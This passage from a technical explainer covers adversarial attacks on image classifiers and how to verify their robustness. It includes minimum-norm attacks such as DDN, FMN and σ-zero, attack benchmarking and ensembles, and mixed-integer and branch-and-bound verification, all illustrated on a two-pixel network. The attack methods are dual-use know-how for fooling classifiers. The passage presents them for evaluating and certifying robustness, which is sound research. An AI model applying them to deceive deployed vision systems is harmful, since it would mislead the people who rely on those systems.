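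3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly that ℓ2 length, and clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

The attack returns the closest adversarial example it found. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each success and failure together multiply the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, the radius shrinks by 0.25% per pair, so the search becomes finer as it converges. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the untargeted attack took less than 10 minutes and did better than Carlini and Wagner's, which took over 35 hours.

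DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to all four norms with FMN. DDN forces the perturbation's size to equal the current radius, which hampers the search in other norms, especially those that favour few changed pixels. FMN also allows smaller perturbations. Until it finds its first adversarial example, FMN sets the radius to the current perturbation's size plus DeepFool's linear estimate of the remaining distance. After that, it shrinks or expands the radius by a percentage that decays over the run. It follows the gradient of the margin instead of cross-entropy.

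DDN and FMN also stay on the line x1 + x2 = 1 if they start at x0, so they find no adversarial perturbation in the two-pixel network. FMN can instead start from an image of another class, such as the all-white image (1, 1), whose margin is −1.5. Before its gradient steps, it runs a ten-step binary search between this image and x0. The margin changes sign at (0.625, 0.625), so the binary search alone locates the true minimum to within 0.0005. Other starting images would work less well, but they also put the search on the far side of the boundary, where the gradient isn't zero.

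The constant can also change within a single run, which avoids a separate run for each value. A primal-dual attack alternates between moving the image to lower the penalised objective and raising the weight on misclassification while the network still classifies the image correctly. An augmented-Lagrangian attack works similarly but adds a term that makes the penalty grow faster than the violation. Scionis and colleagues use attacks of both types, along with their own APGD-min, which adapts Auto-PGD to search for the smallest perturbation. APGD-min takes its first radius from the linear estimate, then shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it otherwise. The step size scales with the radius, and at checkpoints APGD-min halves the step and returns to the best adversarial example so far.

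### Counting changed pixels

Gradient search can't minimize the ℓ0 norm directly because the norm only counts the pixels changed. Changing a pixel by 0.001 adds as much to the count as changing it by 1, so the count is constant except for a jump where the change is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead ran their ℓ2 attack, froze the pixels that mattered least, and repeated the attack on the rest. The resulting set of pixels may not be the smallest possible.

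Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth stand-in, the sum over all values of

δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 then counts as 0.99, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, a change of 0.01 as 0.09 and a change of 0.001 as 0.001. The function has a slope, so gradient descent can shrink small changes towards zero, but it rarely makes them exactly zero. When the researchers used gradient descent alone, the attack changed every value slightly. So after each step, σ-zero resets all changes below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image is adversarial and falls while it is not.

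The objective has no constant to tune. The size term is divided by the number of pixel values, so it never exceeds 1. The misclassification term is at least 1 while the network classifies the image correctly and zero once it doesn't. Any adversarial example therefore has a lower objective than any correctly classified image with the same perturbation size. Once the image is misclassified, the search only has to reduce the perturbation's size.

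On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero needed a median of 11 changed values out of 3,072, while FMN needed 26. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the medians were 5 for σ-zero and 12 for FMN. The next-best attack on that network had a median of 7, but it had to start from an image that was already adversarial and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. These medians are upper bounds, because finding the true ℓ0 minimum is NP-hard.

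### Measuring how close an attack comes

Nobody knows the true minimum perturbation for large networks, so in *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compare attacks with the best known result. They run every attack on the same networks and take, for each image, the smallest distance that any of them found. To keep the comparison fair, they limit each attack to the same total number of forward and backward passes through the network. They then keep the best adversarial example it found, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

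An attack's score, its optimality, compares areas under curves of accuracy against budget. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the best-known curve, ρ the accuracy on unaltered images and ε0 the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. Then

optimality = (ρε0 − A) / (ρε0 − A*).

For example, a network might classify two images correctly, with best-known distances of 0.1 and 0.2, while an attack finds distances of 0.12 and 0.2. Each area is the average distance, so A* = 0.15 and A = 0.16. With ε0 = 0.2, the optimality is 0.04/0.05 = 80%. If we add a third image on which every attack finds a distance of 1, the same attack scores 98.8%, although it is no better on the first two. A few very robust images can therefore push all scores close to 100%, so small differences near the top may still matter.

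The benchmark covered 102 implementations of 20 attacks and revealed five programming errors. In a later summary, Cinà and colleagues name σ-zero, DDN, Auto-PGD and a primal-dual attack, PDPGD, as the attacks that consistently performed best. High optimality can require a lot of computation. Auto-PGD needed more than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet.

### Combining attacks within a query limit

A ranking of single attacks doesn't show which ones work well together. Scionis and colleagues studied combinations of seven attacks, each in several versions, with different random starts and with each of the nine strongest wrong classes as a target. They call the best-known curve from the whole pool the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes too much computation for routine use, so they looked for small ensembles that come close to the frontier within a fixed number of queries, where a query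 is one forward or backward pass.

They tested 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 of the networks to build the ensembles and held back 13. A greedy procedure distributed the queries:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack and each larger allowance, in hundreds up to 1,000, compute how much the ensemble's average optimality on the 17 networks would rise per extra query.
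3. Grant the allowance with the highest value.
4. Repeat until the total runs out or nothing improves the ensemble.

The researchers recorded the results at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. At the largest total, σ-zero received 8,500 queries in the ℓ0 ensemble, and the versions of APGD-min received 9,000 in the ℓ1 ensemble. DDN ranks high in AttackBench but received no queries in the ℓ2 ensemble, which can happen when the other attacks already find the same failures.

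The table below compares average optimality with AutoAttack's on the 13 held-out networks. The last two columns show on how many networks the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, first by optimality and then by accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
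| ℓ2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ℓ2 result is the most convincing. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble already matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 curves and at the usual ε on all 13 networks, while AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries for a single ε. The whole-curve comparison may be a little unfair to AutoAttack, which gives only one accuracy per run. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran it at ten values of ε per network and joined the points with straight lines. The lines lie above the true curve wherever it is convex, which lowers AutoAttack's score.

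The curves also show that the most robust network can change with the perturbation budget. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together keeps 58.9% accuracy, while one trained only against ℓ∞ keeps 71.1%. At larger budgets, the first network is more accurate. Under ℓ∞, the researchers saw only one such reversal beyond the usual ε, between two ImageNet networks, although all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking as the budget varied.

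To rank networks without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each network's curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical best network, whose distance on each image is the largest that any network in the set reached. The two CIFAR-10 networks then score almost the same, with 60.4% for the first and 59.5% for the second. Giving equal weight to every budget up to the largest distance in the set is still a choice. The index also depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ is 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

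To use fewer queries, Scionis and colleagues suggest that a tester can reject a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, because further attacks can only lower the new network's curve. But further attacks could lower the established network's curve too, so the order of the curves doesn't prove which network is more robust without a lower bound for the established network.

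The frontier has the same weakness, since it is the best result of the attacks tried and has not been proved optimal. If one attack found the two-pixel failure at (0.65, 0.65) and the others found nothing, that failure would define the frontier with a distance of 0.15, although the minimum is 0.125. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it does not faithfully test defences that make gradients useless.

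### Searches that miss failures within reach

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) provide direct evidence of missed failures in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* An ℓ1 budget limits the total change but lets an attack concentrate it on a few pixels. In the two-pixel network, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the second pixel, by about 0.167. If no pixel may change by more than 0.15, the minimum rises to 0.2, with 0.05 on the first pixel. The researchers added such a cap to three ℓ1 attacks, including FMN and Auto-PGD, to find out how much it increases the smallest perturbation on real networks.

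The cap only slightly reduced success rates on ordinarily trained networks. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, a cap of 32/255 or tighter kept at least 95% of the original success rate, with a median of 97%. The median largest change to a single value fell by 80%, and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many values. The attack has to apply the cap during the search. When the researchers instead clipped finished FMN perturbations to 16/255, the success rate on one CIFAR-10 network was 3.8%, compared with 91.9% for a search under the same cap. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks. On two of them, every cap the researchers tried reduced Auto-PGD's success rate by more than 5% of its original value.

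On one ImageNet network, a cap of 32/255 raised Auto-PGD's success rate from 63.5% to 78.75%. A cap only removes perturbations from the allowed set, so the uncapped search could have found the same failures, but it missed failures on at least 15% of the images. Shirian and colleagues ran both searches five times instead of once on a second ImageNet network. The uncapped success rate rose from 88.7% to 92.4%, and the rate under a cap of 64/255 rose from 92.7% to 94.4%, which halved the gap from 4 to 2 percentage points.

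## Writing a trained network as a mixed-integer program

A proof that no adversarial example exists has to cover every allowed image. For a ReLU network, we can write the network, the allowed perturbations and the condition for a wrong answer as one set of constraints. Every adversarial example satisfies all of these constraints, so if nothing satisfies them all, no adversarial example exists.

### Linear constraints and binary variables

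A linear program is an optimisation problem in which a linear function of real variables is minimised subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle large linear programs efficiently. The points that satisfy the linear constraints form a convex set, so the point halfway between any two of them also satisfies the constraints.

A ReLU doesn't have this property. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on the graph of y = max(0, s), but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not, because the ReLU of 0 is 0. So no set of linear constraints on s and y can describe a ReLU exactly. A binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1, makes an exact description possible by selecting which of two sets of linear constraints applies. Adding such variables turns the linear program into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

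### One ReLU

Suppose that a ReLU's input s stays between l and u for every allowed image. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is stable and y = s. If u is at most 0, it is stable too, and y = 0. Neither case needs a binary variable. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable, and Tjeng and colleagues encode it with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ s − l(1 − a)

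To see that these give exactly y = max(0, s), take the two values of a in turn.

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The second inequality then requires s ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ s − l, which holds because s ≥ l.

If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ s, which together with y ≥ s gives y = s. The first inequality then becomes s ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which holds because s is at most u.

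So a = 1 means the ReLU is on and a = 0 means it is off. At s = 0, the constraints allow either value of a, and y = 0 in both cases.

The proof depends on l and u being correct. If s exceeds u for an allowed image, no value of y satisfies the constraints, and the program excludes that image without warning. The solver could then report that a network is robust even though the excluded image makes it fail. Bounds that are too wide are safe but slow the solver down. A simple way to get valid bounds is to carry the range of each pixel forward through the layers.

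### The other layers

Many layers are linear, so each output needs only one equation. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. In a convolution, it is a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, with the same weights at every position. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network. During training, the rescaling depends on the other images in the batch, but a trained network uses fixed constants, so the operation is linear. Dropout switches off random units during training and does nothing in a trained network.

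Max-pooling returns the largest of several inputs, y = max(x_1, …, x_k), and isn't linear. Let l_i and u_i be the bounds on x_i, and let U_i be the largest upper bound among the other inputs. Tjeng and colleagues give each input a binary variable a_i and require

- y ≥ x_i for every i
- y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i)(U_i − l_i) for every i
- a_1 + … + a_k = 1

Exactly one of the binary variables equals 1. For the corresponding input x_i, the second line becomes y ≤ x_i. The first line makes y at least as large as every input, so y = x_i and x_i is the maximum. For any other input x_j, the right-hand side of the second line is x_j + U_j − l_j, which is at least U_j because x_j ≥ l_j. Since y equals an input other than x_j, it can't exceed U_j, so the second line doesn't rule out any valid value of y.

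When encoding a maximum, we can drop any input whose upper bound is below another input's lower bound. For example, if four inputs have the ranges 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.9, 0 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.7, the maximum is at least 0.5, so we can drop the first and the third. One binary variable is then enough to choose between the remaining two.

### Making a wrong class win

For a chosen target class i, the condition for failure is one linear constraint, f_i(x′) ≥ f_y(x′). Solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so the constraint counts a tie as a failure. A proof that the constraints have no solution also rules out ties.

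An untargeted test accepts any wrong class, and "class 1 wins or class 2 wins or …" isn't a linear constraint. We could solve a separate program for each wrong class. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, put all the classes into one program. They add a binary variable c_i for each wrong class and require

- f_i ≥ f_y − M(1 − c_i) for every wrong class i
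- the sum of the c_i to be at least 1

M is a constant large enough that the first line always holds when c_i = 0. At least one c_i must equal 1, and that class must then score at least as high as the correct one. Changing the 1 in the second line to 2 would require two wrong classes to match or beat the correct class. Instead of these constraints, Tjeng and colleagues apply the max-pooling constraints to the wrong classes' scores and compare the result with f_y. They also drop any class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score.

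The softmax that turns scores into probabilities contains exponentials, which don't fit into a linear program. But it preserves the order of the scores, so we can leave it out. Cheng and colleagues show that we can still constrain confidence, because one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α. For example, to require a wrong class to be at least twice as probable as the right one, we add ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to f_y in the constraint.

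### The two-pixel network in full

In the two-pixel network, a budget of ε = 0.15 around (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.35 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.65 and 0.35 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.65. The first ReLU's input, x1 − x2 + 0.2, is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.65 + 0.2 = −0.1 and at most 0.65 − 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.5. The second's, x1 + x2 − 1.1, lies between 0.7 − 1.1 = −0.4 and 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2. Both ReLUs are unstable, so the program needs two binary variables:

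| | First ReLU | Second ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Input | s1 = x1 − x2 + 0.2 | s2 = x1 + x2 − 1.1 |
| Range of the input | −0.1 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| y ≥ 0 | y1 ≥ 0 | y2 ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ s | y1 ≥ s1 | y2 ≥ s2 |
| y ≤ u·a | y1 ≤ 0.5·a1 | y2 ≤ 0.2·a2 |
| y ≤ s − l(1 − a) | y1 ≤ s1 + 0.1(1 − a1) | y2 ≤ s2 + 0.4(1 − a2) |
| Binary variable | a1 is 0 or 1 | a2 is 0 or 1 |

The margin is 0.1 + y1 − 2·y2, and the network fails when the margin is at most zero. This condition and the pixel ranges complete the program.

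Once we fix a1 and a2, what remains is an ordinary linear program, and with only two binary variables we can go through all four. Instead of asking only whether a failure exists, we can minimise the margin in each case:

| a1 | a2 | Margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 − x1 − 3·x2 | −0.1, at (0.65, 0.65) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 + x1 − x2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.3 − 2·x1 − 2·x2 | 0.1, at (0.45, 0.65) |
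| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third row covers only the image (0.45, 0.65), where both ReLU inputs are zero. No other image in the box allows the first ReLU to be off and the second on. The lowest margin in the box is −0.1, so the network isn't robust at this budget. Gradient search from the original image stopped at a margin of 0.1, which is the lowest margin in each of the other three cases.

### Searching for the nearest failure

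With a fixed budget, the solver can stop as soon as it finds a solution with a margin of zero or less. To find the minimum distortion, we remove the budget and minimise the distance, and the solver must also prove that no closer failure exists. The form of this objective depends on the norm.

We can minimise either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ1 distance with a linear objective. For ℓ∞, we add a variable t and require t ≥ x′_j − x_j and t ≥ x_j − x′_j for every pixel value j. Then t is at least as large as every change, and minimising t brings it down to the largest one. For ℓ1, we give each pixel value its own variable d_j with the same two constraints and minimise the sum of the d_j.

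For ℓ2, we minimise the sum of the squared changes, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program. Tjeng and colleagues point out that none of the three norms needs additional binary variables. But Justin, Sun and colleagues say in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (2025) that linear programs are generally much easier to solve than quadratic ones. Counting changed pixels (ℓ0) does need a binary variable z_j for each value. The constraints −z_j ≤ x′_j − x_j ≤ z_j keep a value unchanged unless z_j = 1, and we minimise the sum of the z_j.

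For the two-pixel network we can prove by hand that the minimum distortions given earlier are correct. Let δ1 and δ2 be the changes to the two pixels. The margin can reach zero only if the second ReLU is on, so y2 = x1 + x2 − 1.1. The first ReLU's output is never less than its input, so y1 ≥ x1 − x2 + 0.2. Together these give

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − x1 − 3·x2 = 0.5 − δ1 − 3·δ2.

Every failure must therefore satisfy δ1 + 3·δ2 ≥ 0.5. If neither change exceeds t, the left-hand side is at most 4t, so t must be at least 0.125. At (0.625, 0.625) the ReLUs output 0.2 and 0.15, and the margin is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0. The minimum ℓ∞ distortion is therefore exactly 0.125. The same inequality confirms the minimum in the other two norms:

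| Norm | Minimum distortion | Nearest image with margin zero |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.125 | (0.625, 0.625) |
| ℓ2 | 0.158 | (0.55, 0.65) |
| ℓ1 | 0.167 | (0.5, 0.667) |

Minimising a distance makes it harder to choose l and u, because they must be valid over the whole region that the solver searches. With no budget, the two ReLU inputs range from −0.8 to 1.2 and from −1.1 to 0.9, which is much wider than before. A known adversarial example can shrink this region. The failure at (0.65, 0.65) has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.15, so the nearest failure in ℓ∞ must lie in the box for ε = 0.15, and the narrow bounds remain valid. This box is too small for ℓ1, because the nearest failure moves the second pixel by 0.167. If we kept the pixel ranges for ε = 0.15, the solver would wrongly return 0.2 as the minimum ℓ1 distance.

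Gradient search can supply the known example. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, note that fixing the image determines every other variable, except the binary variable of a ReLU whose input is exactly zero. We can therefore turn any adversarial example into a full solution by running the network on it, and the solver can then try to improve on that solution.

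### Which networks and perturbations fit

The encoding is exact for any network built from linear and piecewise-linear operations. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve, so the encoding can't represent it exactly. We can enclose it between piecewise-linear curves, one above and one below, but the program then allows outputs that the network never produces. As with any incomplete verifier, a proof of robustness still holds, but we need to run the network on any image the solver returns to check whether the failure is real.

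Cheng and colleagues faced this problem with the arctangent, another S-shaped curve. Between −1 and 1, they replaced it with a quadratic formula that is off by less than 0.0038, and they used a binary variable to handle the formula's absolute value. Because they allow for the approximation error, their result is only a lower bound on the minimum distortion. The formula also puts quadratic terms in the constraints, so the program is no longer a MILP.

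Softmax attention, the central operation in transformer networks, is harder to write as a mixed-integer program. The softmax is inside the network, so we can't drop it as we can at the output. Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the image, first to compute the attention weights and then to apply them, and a product of two variables isn't linear. Fischetti and Jo give the same reason for not using their program to train networks. In training, the weights are variables too, and the network multiplies them by the outputs of earlier layers.

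The set of allowed images must be a polyhedron (a region defined by linear inequalities) or a union of several polyhedra. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets both define polyhedra, while an ℓ2 budget adds a quadratic constraint. Fischetti and Jo minimise the ℓ1 distance and also limit how much each pixel may change. Changing two or three pixels was enough to make their small MNIST networks misread a digit when there was no such limit, but more pixels had to change under a limit of 0.2 per pixel.

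A mixed-integer program can also encode other changes to an image. Adding the same brightness b to every pixel needs only one new variable. Tjeng and colleagues also mention blurring and other convolutions of the original image. The original pixels are constants, so each new pixel is a linear function of the unknown filter weights. We can't encode rotation directly because pixel values don't depend linearly on the angle.

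### Four early versions

Four groups published versions of this program in 2017. Cheng and colleagues use a separate constant M for each ReLU, chosen so that that ReLU's input always lies between −M and M. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) uses a single "sufficiently large" M for the whole network.

Fischetti and Jo write the ReLU's input s as y − r, where y is the output and r is the size of the negative part. Both are nonnegative, and a binary variable a forces one of them to be zero through the constraints y ≤ M⁺·a and r ≤ M⁻(1 − a), where M⁺ and M⁻ are separate constants for the positive and negative sides. Substituting M⁺ = u, M⁻ = −l and r = y − s gives the inequalities of Tjeng and colleagues.

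| | Constants | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | one M per ReLU | smallest ℓ1 perturbation over all images of a class |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | one M for the network | can any allowed input produce a given output? |
| Fischetti and Jo | M⁺ and M⁻ per ReLU | smallest ℓ1 perturbation of one image |
| Tjeng and colleagues | l and u per ReLU | failure within a budget, or smallest perturbation of one image |

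Lomuscio and Maganti address a more general problem than finding adversarial examples, and their program does not minimise a distance. They applied it to a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. In under a second, the solver found a state in which the network pushes the cart the wrong way. For MNIST, they encoded only the layers after the convolutional part.

Cheng and colleagues treat the original image as a variable too, so their program contains two copies of the network, one for the original and one for its perturbed version. If the original could be any image of the class, the smallest perturbation could be zero, since some images lie on the boundary between classes. They therefore require the network to assign the correct class at least α times the probability of any other. For a small game-playing network with 15 hidden units, the smallest perturbation that let two other classes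 match the correct class in probability rose from 0.15 at α = 1.1 to 1.27 at α = 1.7. A bound of this kind covers every confidently classified input, while the other image programs cover one image at a time.

Any constants that are large enough give the same set of solutions, but the choice still matters because solvers first let each a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easier but allows outputs that the ReLU can't produce, and larger constants allow more of them. For example, when the input to the first ReLU of the two-pixel network is zero, its true output is zero. The relaxed constraints allow any output up to 0.083 with l = −0.1 and u = 0.5, up to 0.25 with M = 0.5 on both sides, and up to 5,000 with M = 10,000.

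Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. With separate l and u, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced both with the larger of −l and u, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds, and 3% of the images reached the time limit. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds, which uses the same constraints. Shrinking a symmetric constant helps less consistently. When Cheng and colleagues replaced M = 10,000 with a computed constant for each ReLU, one MNIST proof took 187 seconds instead of 478, but another took 764 instead of 517.

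An automated search has since found the same improvement. In *FormuEvo*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite mixed-integer programs to make them faster to solve. One task was to find the minimum ℓ1 distortion for small networks with 40 inputs. The best rewrite replaced the single M with l and u, and split each pixel change into an increase and a decrease. The average solving time fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds, and the number of cases solved within ten minutes rose from 71 to 86 out of 100. Yuan and colleagues attribute their starting version to Tjeng and colleagues, who already used separate l and u, so part of the gain comes from restoring a known improvement. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

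### Reluplex

Reluplex, a verifier described by Katz and colleagues, handles ReLUs without binary variables. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to satisfy the linear constraints, then corrects the mismatched pairs one at a time.

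On the two-pixel network, the search could start from (0.5, 0.5) with y1 = 0 and y2 = 0.05. The margin is then 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0, so all the linear constraints hold, but neither y1 nor y2 matches the ReLU of its input. Correcting y1 to 0.2 raises the margin to 0.2, and y2 must rise to 0.15 to bring it back to zero. The input to the second ReLU must then be 0.15, so the pixels must add up to 1.25. Brightening both equally gives (0.625, 0.625), where both ReLU outputs are correct and the margin is zero.

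This run didn't require choosing in advance which ReLUs were on. When repairs alone don't produce an answer, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with a ReLU on and one with it off. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes delaying these splits as the key idea, because a solver that treats every ReLU as an either-or choice from the start may have to examine a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. In the worst case, the number of cases Reluplex examines also grows exponentially. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks.

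Reluplex returns only yes or no, so finding a minimum distortion requires a binary search. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) says that it handles ℓ∞ budgets directly and ℓ1 budgets with an extension. Katz and colleagues had reported that general-purpose linear-programming solvers could not handle network verification, but Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer program found minimum ℓ∞ distortions on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues, so the exact ratio is uncertain, although different computers are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

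Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so neither approach, nor any other algorithm, can do it efficiently for all networks unless P = NP. Weng and colleagues showed that approximation can also be hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the minimum ℓ1 distortion of a network with n neurons to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, which is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. Both results concern the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier.

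## Solving the program with bounds, relaxations and branching

At ε = 0.15 the two-pixel network has two unstable ReLUs, so its program splits into four cases, each a linear program. Every further unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases, and 100 unstable ReLUs give about 10^30. Solvers can still handle such programs because they rarely have to check every case. Good bounds show that many ReLUs are stable, which removes their binary variables, and solving a simpler problem can often rule out many of the remaining cases at once.

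### Bounds on the input of each ReLU

Interval arithmetic passes ranges forward through the network. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lowest value and every input with a negative weight is at its highest. The opposite setting gives the highest value. A ReLU then maps the range [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which feeds the next layer.

In the two-pixel network, a budget of ε lets the first ReLU's input range from 0.2 − 2ε to 0.2 + 2ε, and the second's from −0.1 − 2ε to −0.1 + 2ε. Up to ε = 0.05, both ReLUs are stable, with the first always on and the second always off, so the program needs no binary variables and the lowest margin is 0.3 − 2ε. Between 0.05 and 0.1, only the second ReLU needs a binary variable, and above 0.1 both do.

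These ranges are exact because each pixel can move independently. The inputs to later layers can't, since they all depend on the same pixels. For example, at ε = 0.12 the first ReLU's output is at least 0 and the second's is at most 0.14, so interval arithmetic bounds the margin from below by 0.1 − 2 × 0.14 = −0.18. But the first output is zero only if the second pixel is brighter than the first by at least 0.2, and the second output is 0.14 only if both pixels are at 0.62, so no image can produce both values.

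Linear programming gives tighter bounds. To bound one ReLU's input, we take all the constraints for the layers before it, let the binary variables take any value from 0 to 1, and minimise and maximise that input. This accounts for much of the dependence between inputs, but it requires solving two linear programs per ReLU. Cheng and colleagues and Fischetti and Jo instead restricted the binary variables to 0 or 1 at this stage, which gives the best possible bounds but can take exponentially long in deep layers. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a solver can stop early and still return a valid, though looser, bound.

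Their own verifier uses a cheaper scheme, progressive tightening. For each ReLU it does the following:

1. Compute an upper bound with interval arithmetic. If it is at most 0, the ReLU is always off, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound the same way. If it is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, so stop.
3. Only if the ReLU is still unstable, repeat both steps with linear programming.

Stopping early doesn't weaken the encoding of that ReLU, because once we know its input is never positive, it doesn't matter whether the true maximum is −0.1 or −3.

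### The triangle relaxation

After this stage, the solver relaxes the binary variables of the unstable ReLUs in the main program too. For a single ReLU, letting a take any value from 0 to 1 leaves three conditions on the input s and the output y:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ s
- y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against s, these conditions enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU itself runs along the two lower sides, and the third side is the straight line from its left end to its right end. At ε = 0.12 the second ReLU of the two-pixel network has l = −0.34 and u = 0.14, which gives these outputs:

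| Input s2 | True output | Highest relaxed output |
|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.10 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

We can now minimise the relaxed margin 0.1 + y1 − 2·y2. At the minimum, y1 is as low as possible, at max(0, s1), and y2 is as high as possible, on the upper side of its triangle. Brightening the second pixel lowers s1 and raises s2, which both help lower the margin, so we set that pixel to its limit of 0.62. Brightening the first pixel lowers the relaxed margin at a rate of 0.58 through y2, but once the first ReLU is on, it also raises the margin at a rate of 1 through y1. The minimum is therefore where s1 = 0, at the image (0.42, 0.62). There, y1 = 0, y2 can be as high as 0.082, and the relaxed margin is −0.063.

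A positive minimum would have proved the image robust. The negative minimum found here doesn't show whether the image is robust, because it comes from outputs that the network never produces. The real margin at (0.42, 0.62) is 0.1.

### Splitting a ReLU into two cases

Branch and bound removes the slack in the relaxation one ReLU at a time. Suppose we split on the second ReLU at ε = 0.12. If it is off, y2 is zero and the margin is at least 0.1. If it is on, the bound from the previous section gives a margin of at least 0.5 − δ1 − 3·δ2, which is 0.02 when both pixel changes are 0.12. Both minimums are positive, so the image is certified.

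If we split on the first ReLU instead, the proof takes five linear programs rather than three. When the first ReLU is off, the second pixel must be brighter than the first by at least 0.2. The two pixels then sum to at most 1.04, so the second ReLU is off too, the margin is 0.1, and this case needs no further split. But the point (0.42, 0.62) also belongs to the case where the first ReLU is on, because the ReLU's input is zero there. The relaxed minimum in that case is still −0.063, so we have to split on the second ReLU as well.

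At ε = 0.15 the relaxation gives a margin of −0.167, again at an image whose real margin is 0.1. Splitting on the second ReLU gives a margin of 0.1 in the off case, and the on case leads to the known failure at (0.65, 0.65).

The same procedure works for any number of ReLUs:

1. Solve the relaxation for the current case. If its lowest margin is positive, discard the case.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the image that the relaxation returned. If the label is wrong, report the failure and stop.
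3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU, split the case into "on" and "off", and treat each of the two in the same way.

If no cases remain, the image is robust. The cases form a tree, and each case the solver examines is called a node. Discarding a node near the top removes every combination of on and off states below it, so a proof can cover 10^30 combinations without listing them. At worst, however, the solver discards nothing until it reaches the bottom.

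The three methods certify the two-pixel image up to different budgets:

| Method | Certifies every ε below | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.083 | −0.18 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.1 | −0.063 |
| Branch and bound | 0.125 | 0.02 |

Only the last row reaches the true minimum distortion. The first two methods are sound but incomplete.

### How much each improvement saved

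The separate constants l and u were one of three improvements that Tjeng and colleagues removed one at a time in 2017 to measure their effect. The table shows all three, for the same MNIST network and budget as before. Times are average seconds per image:

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving | Total | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
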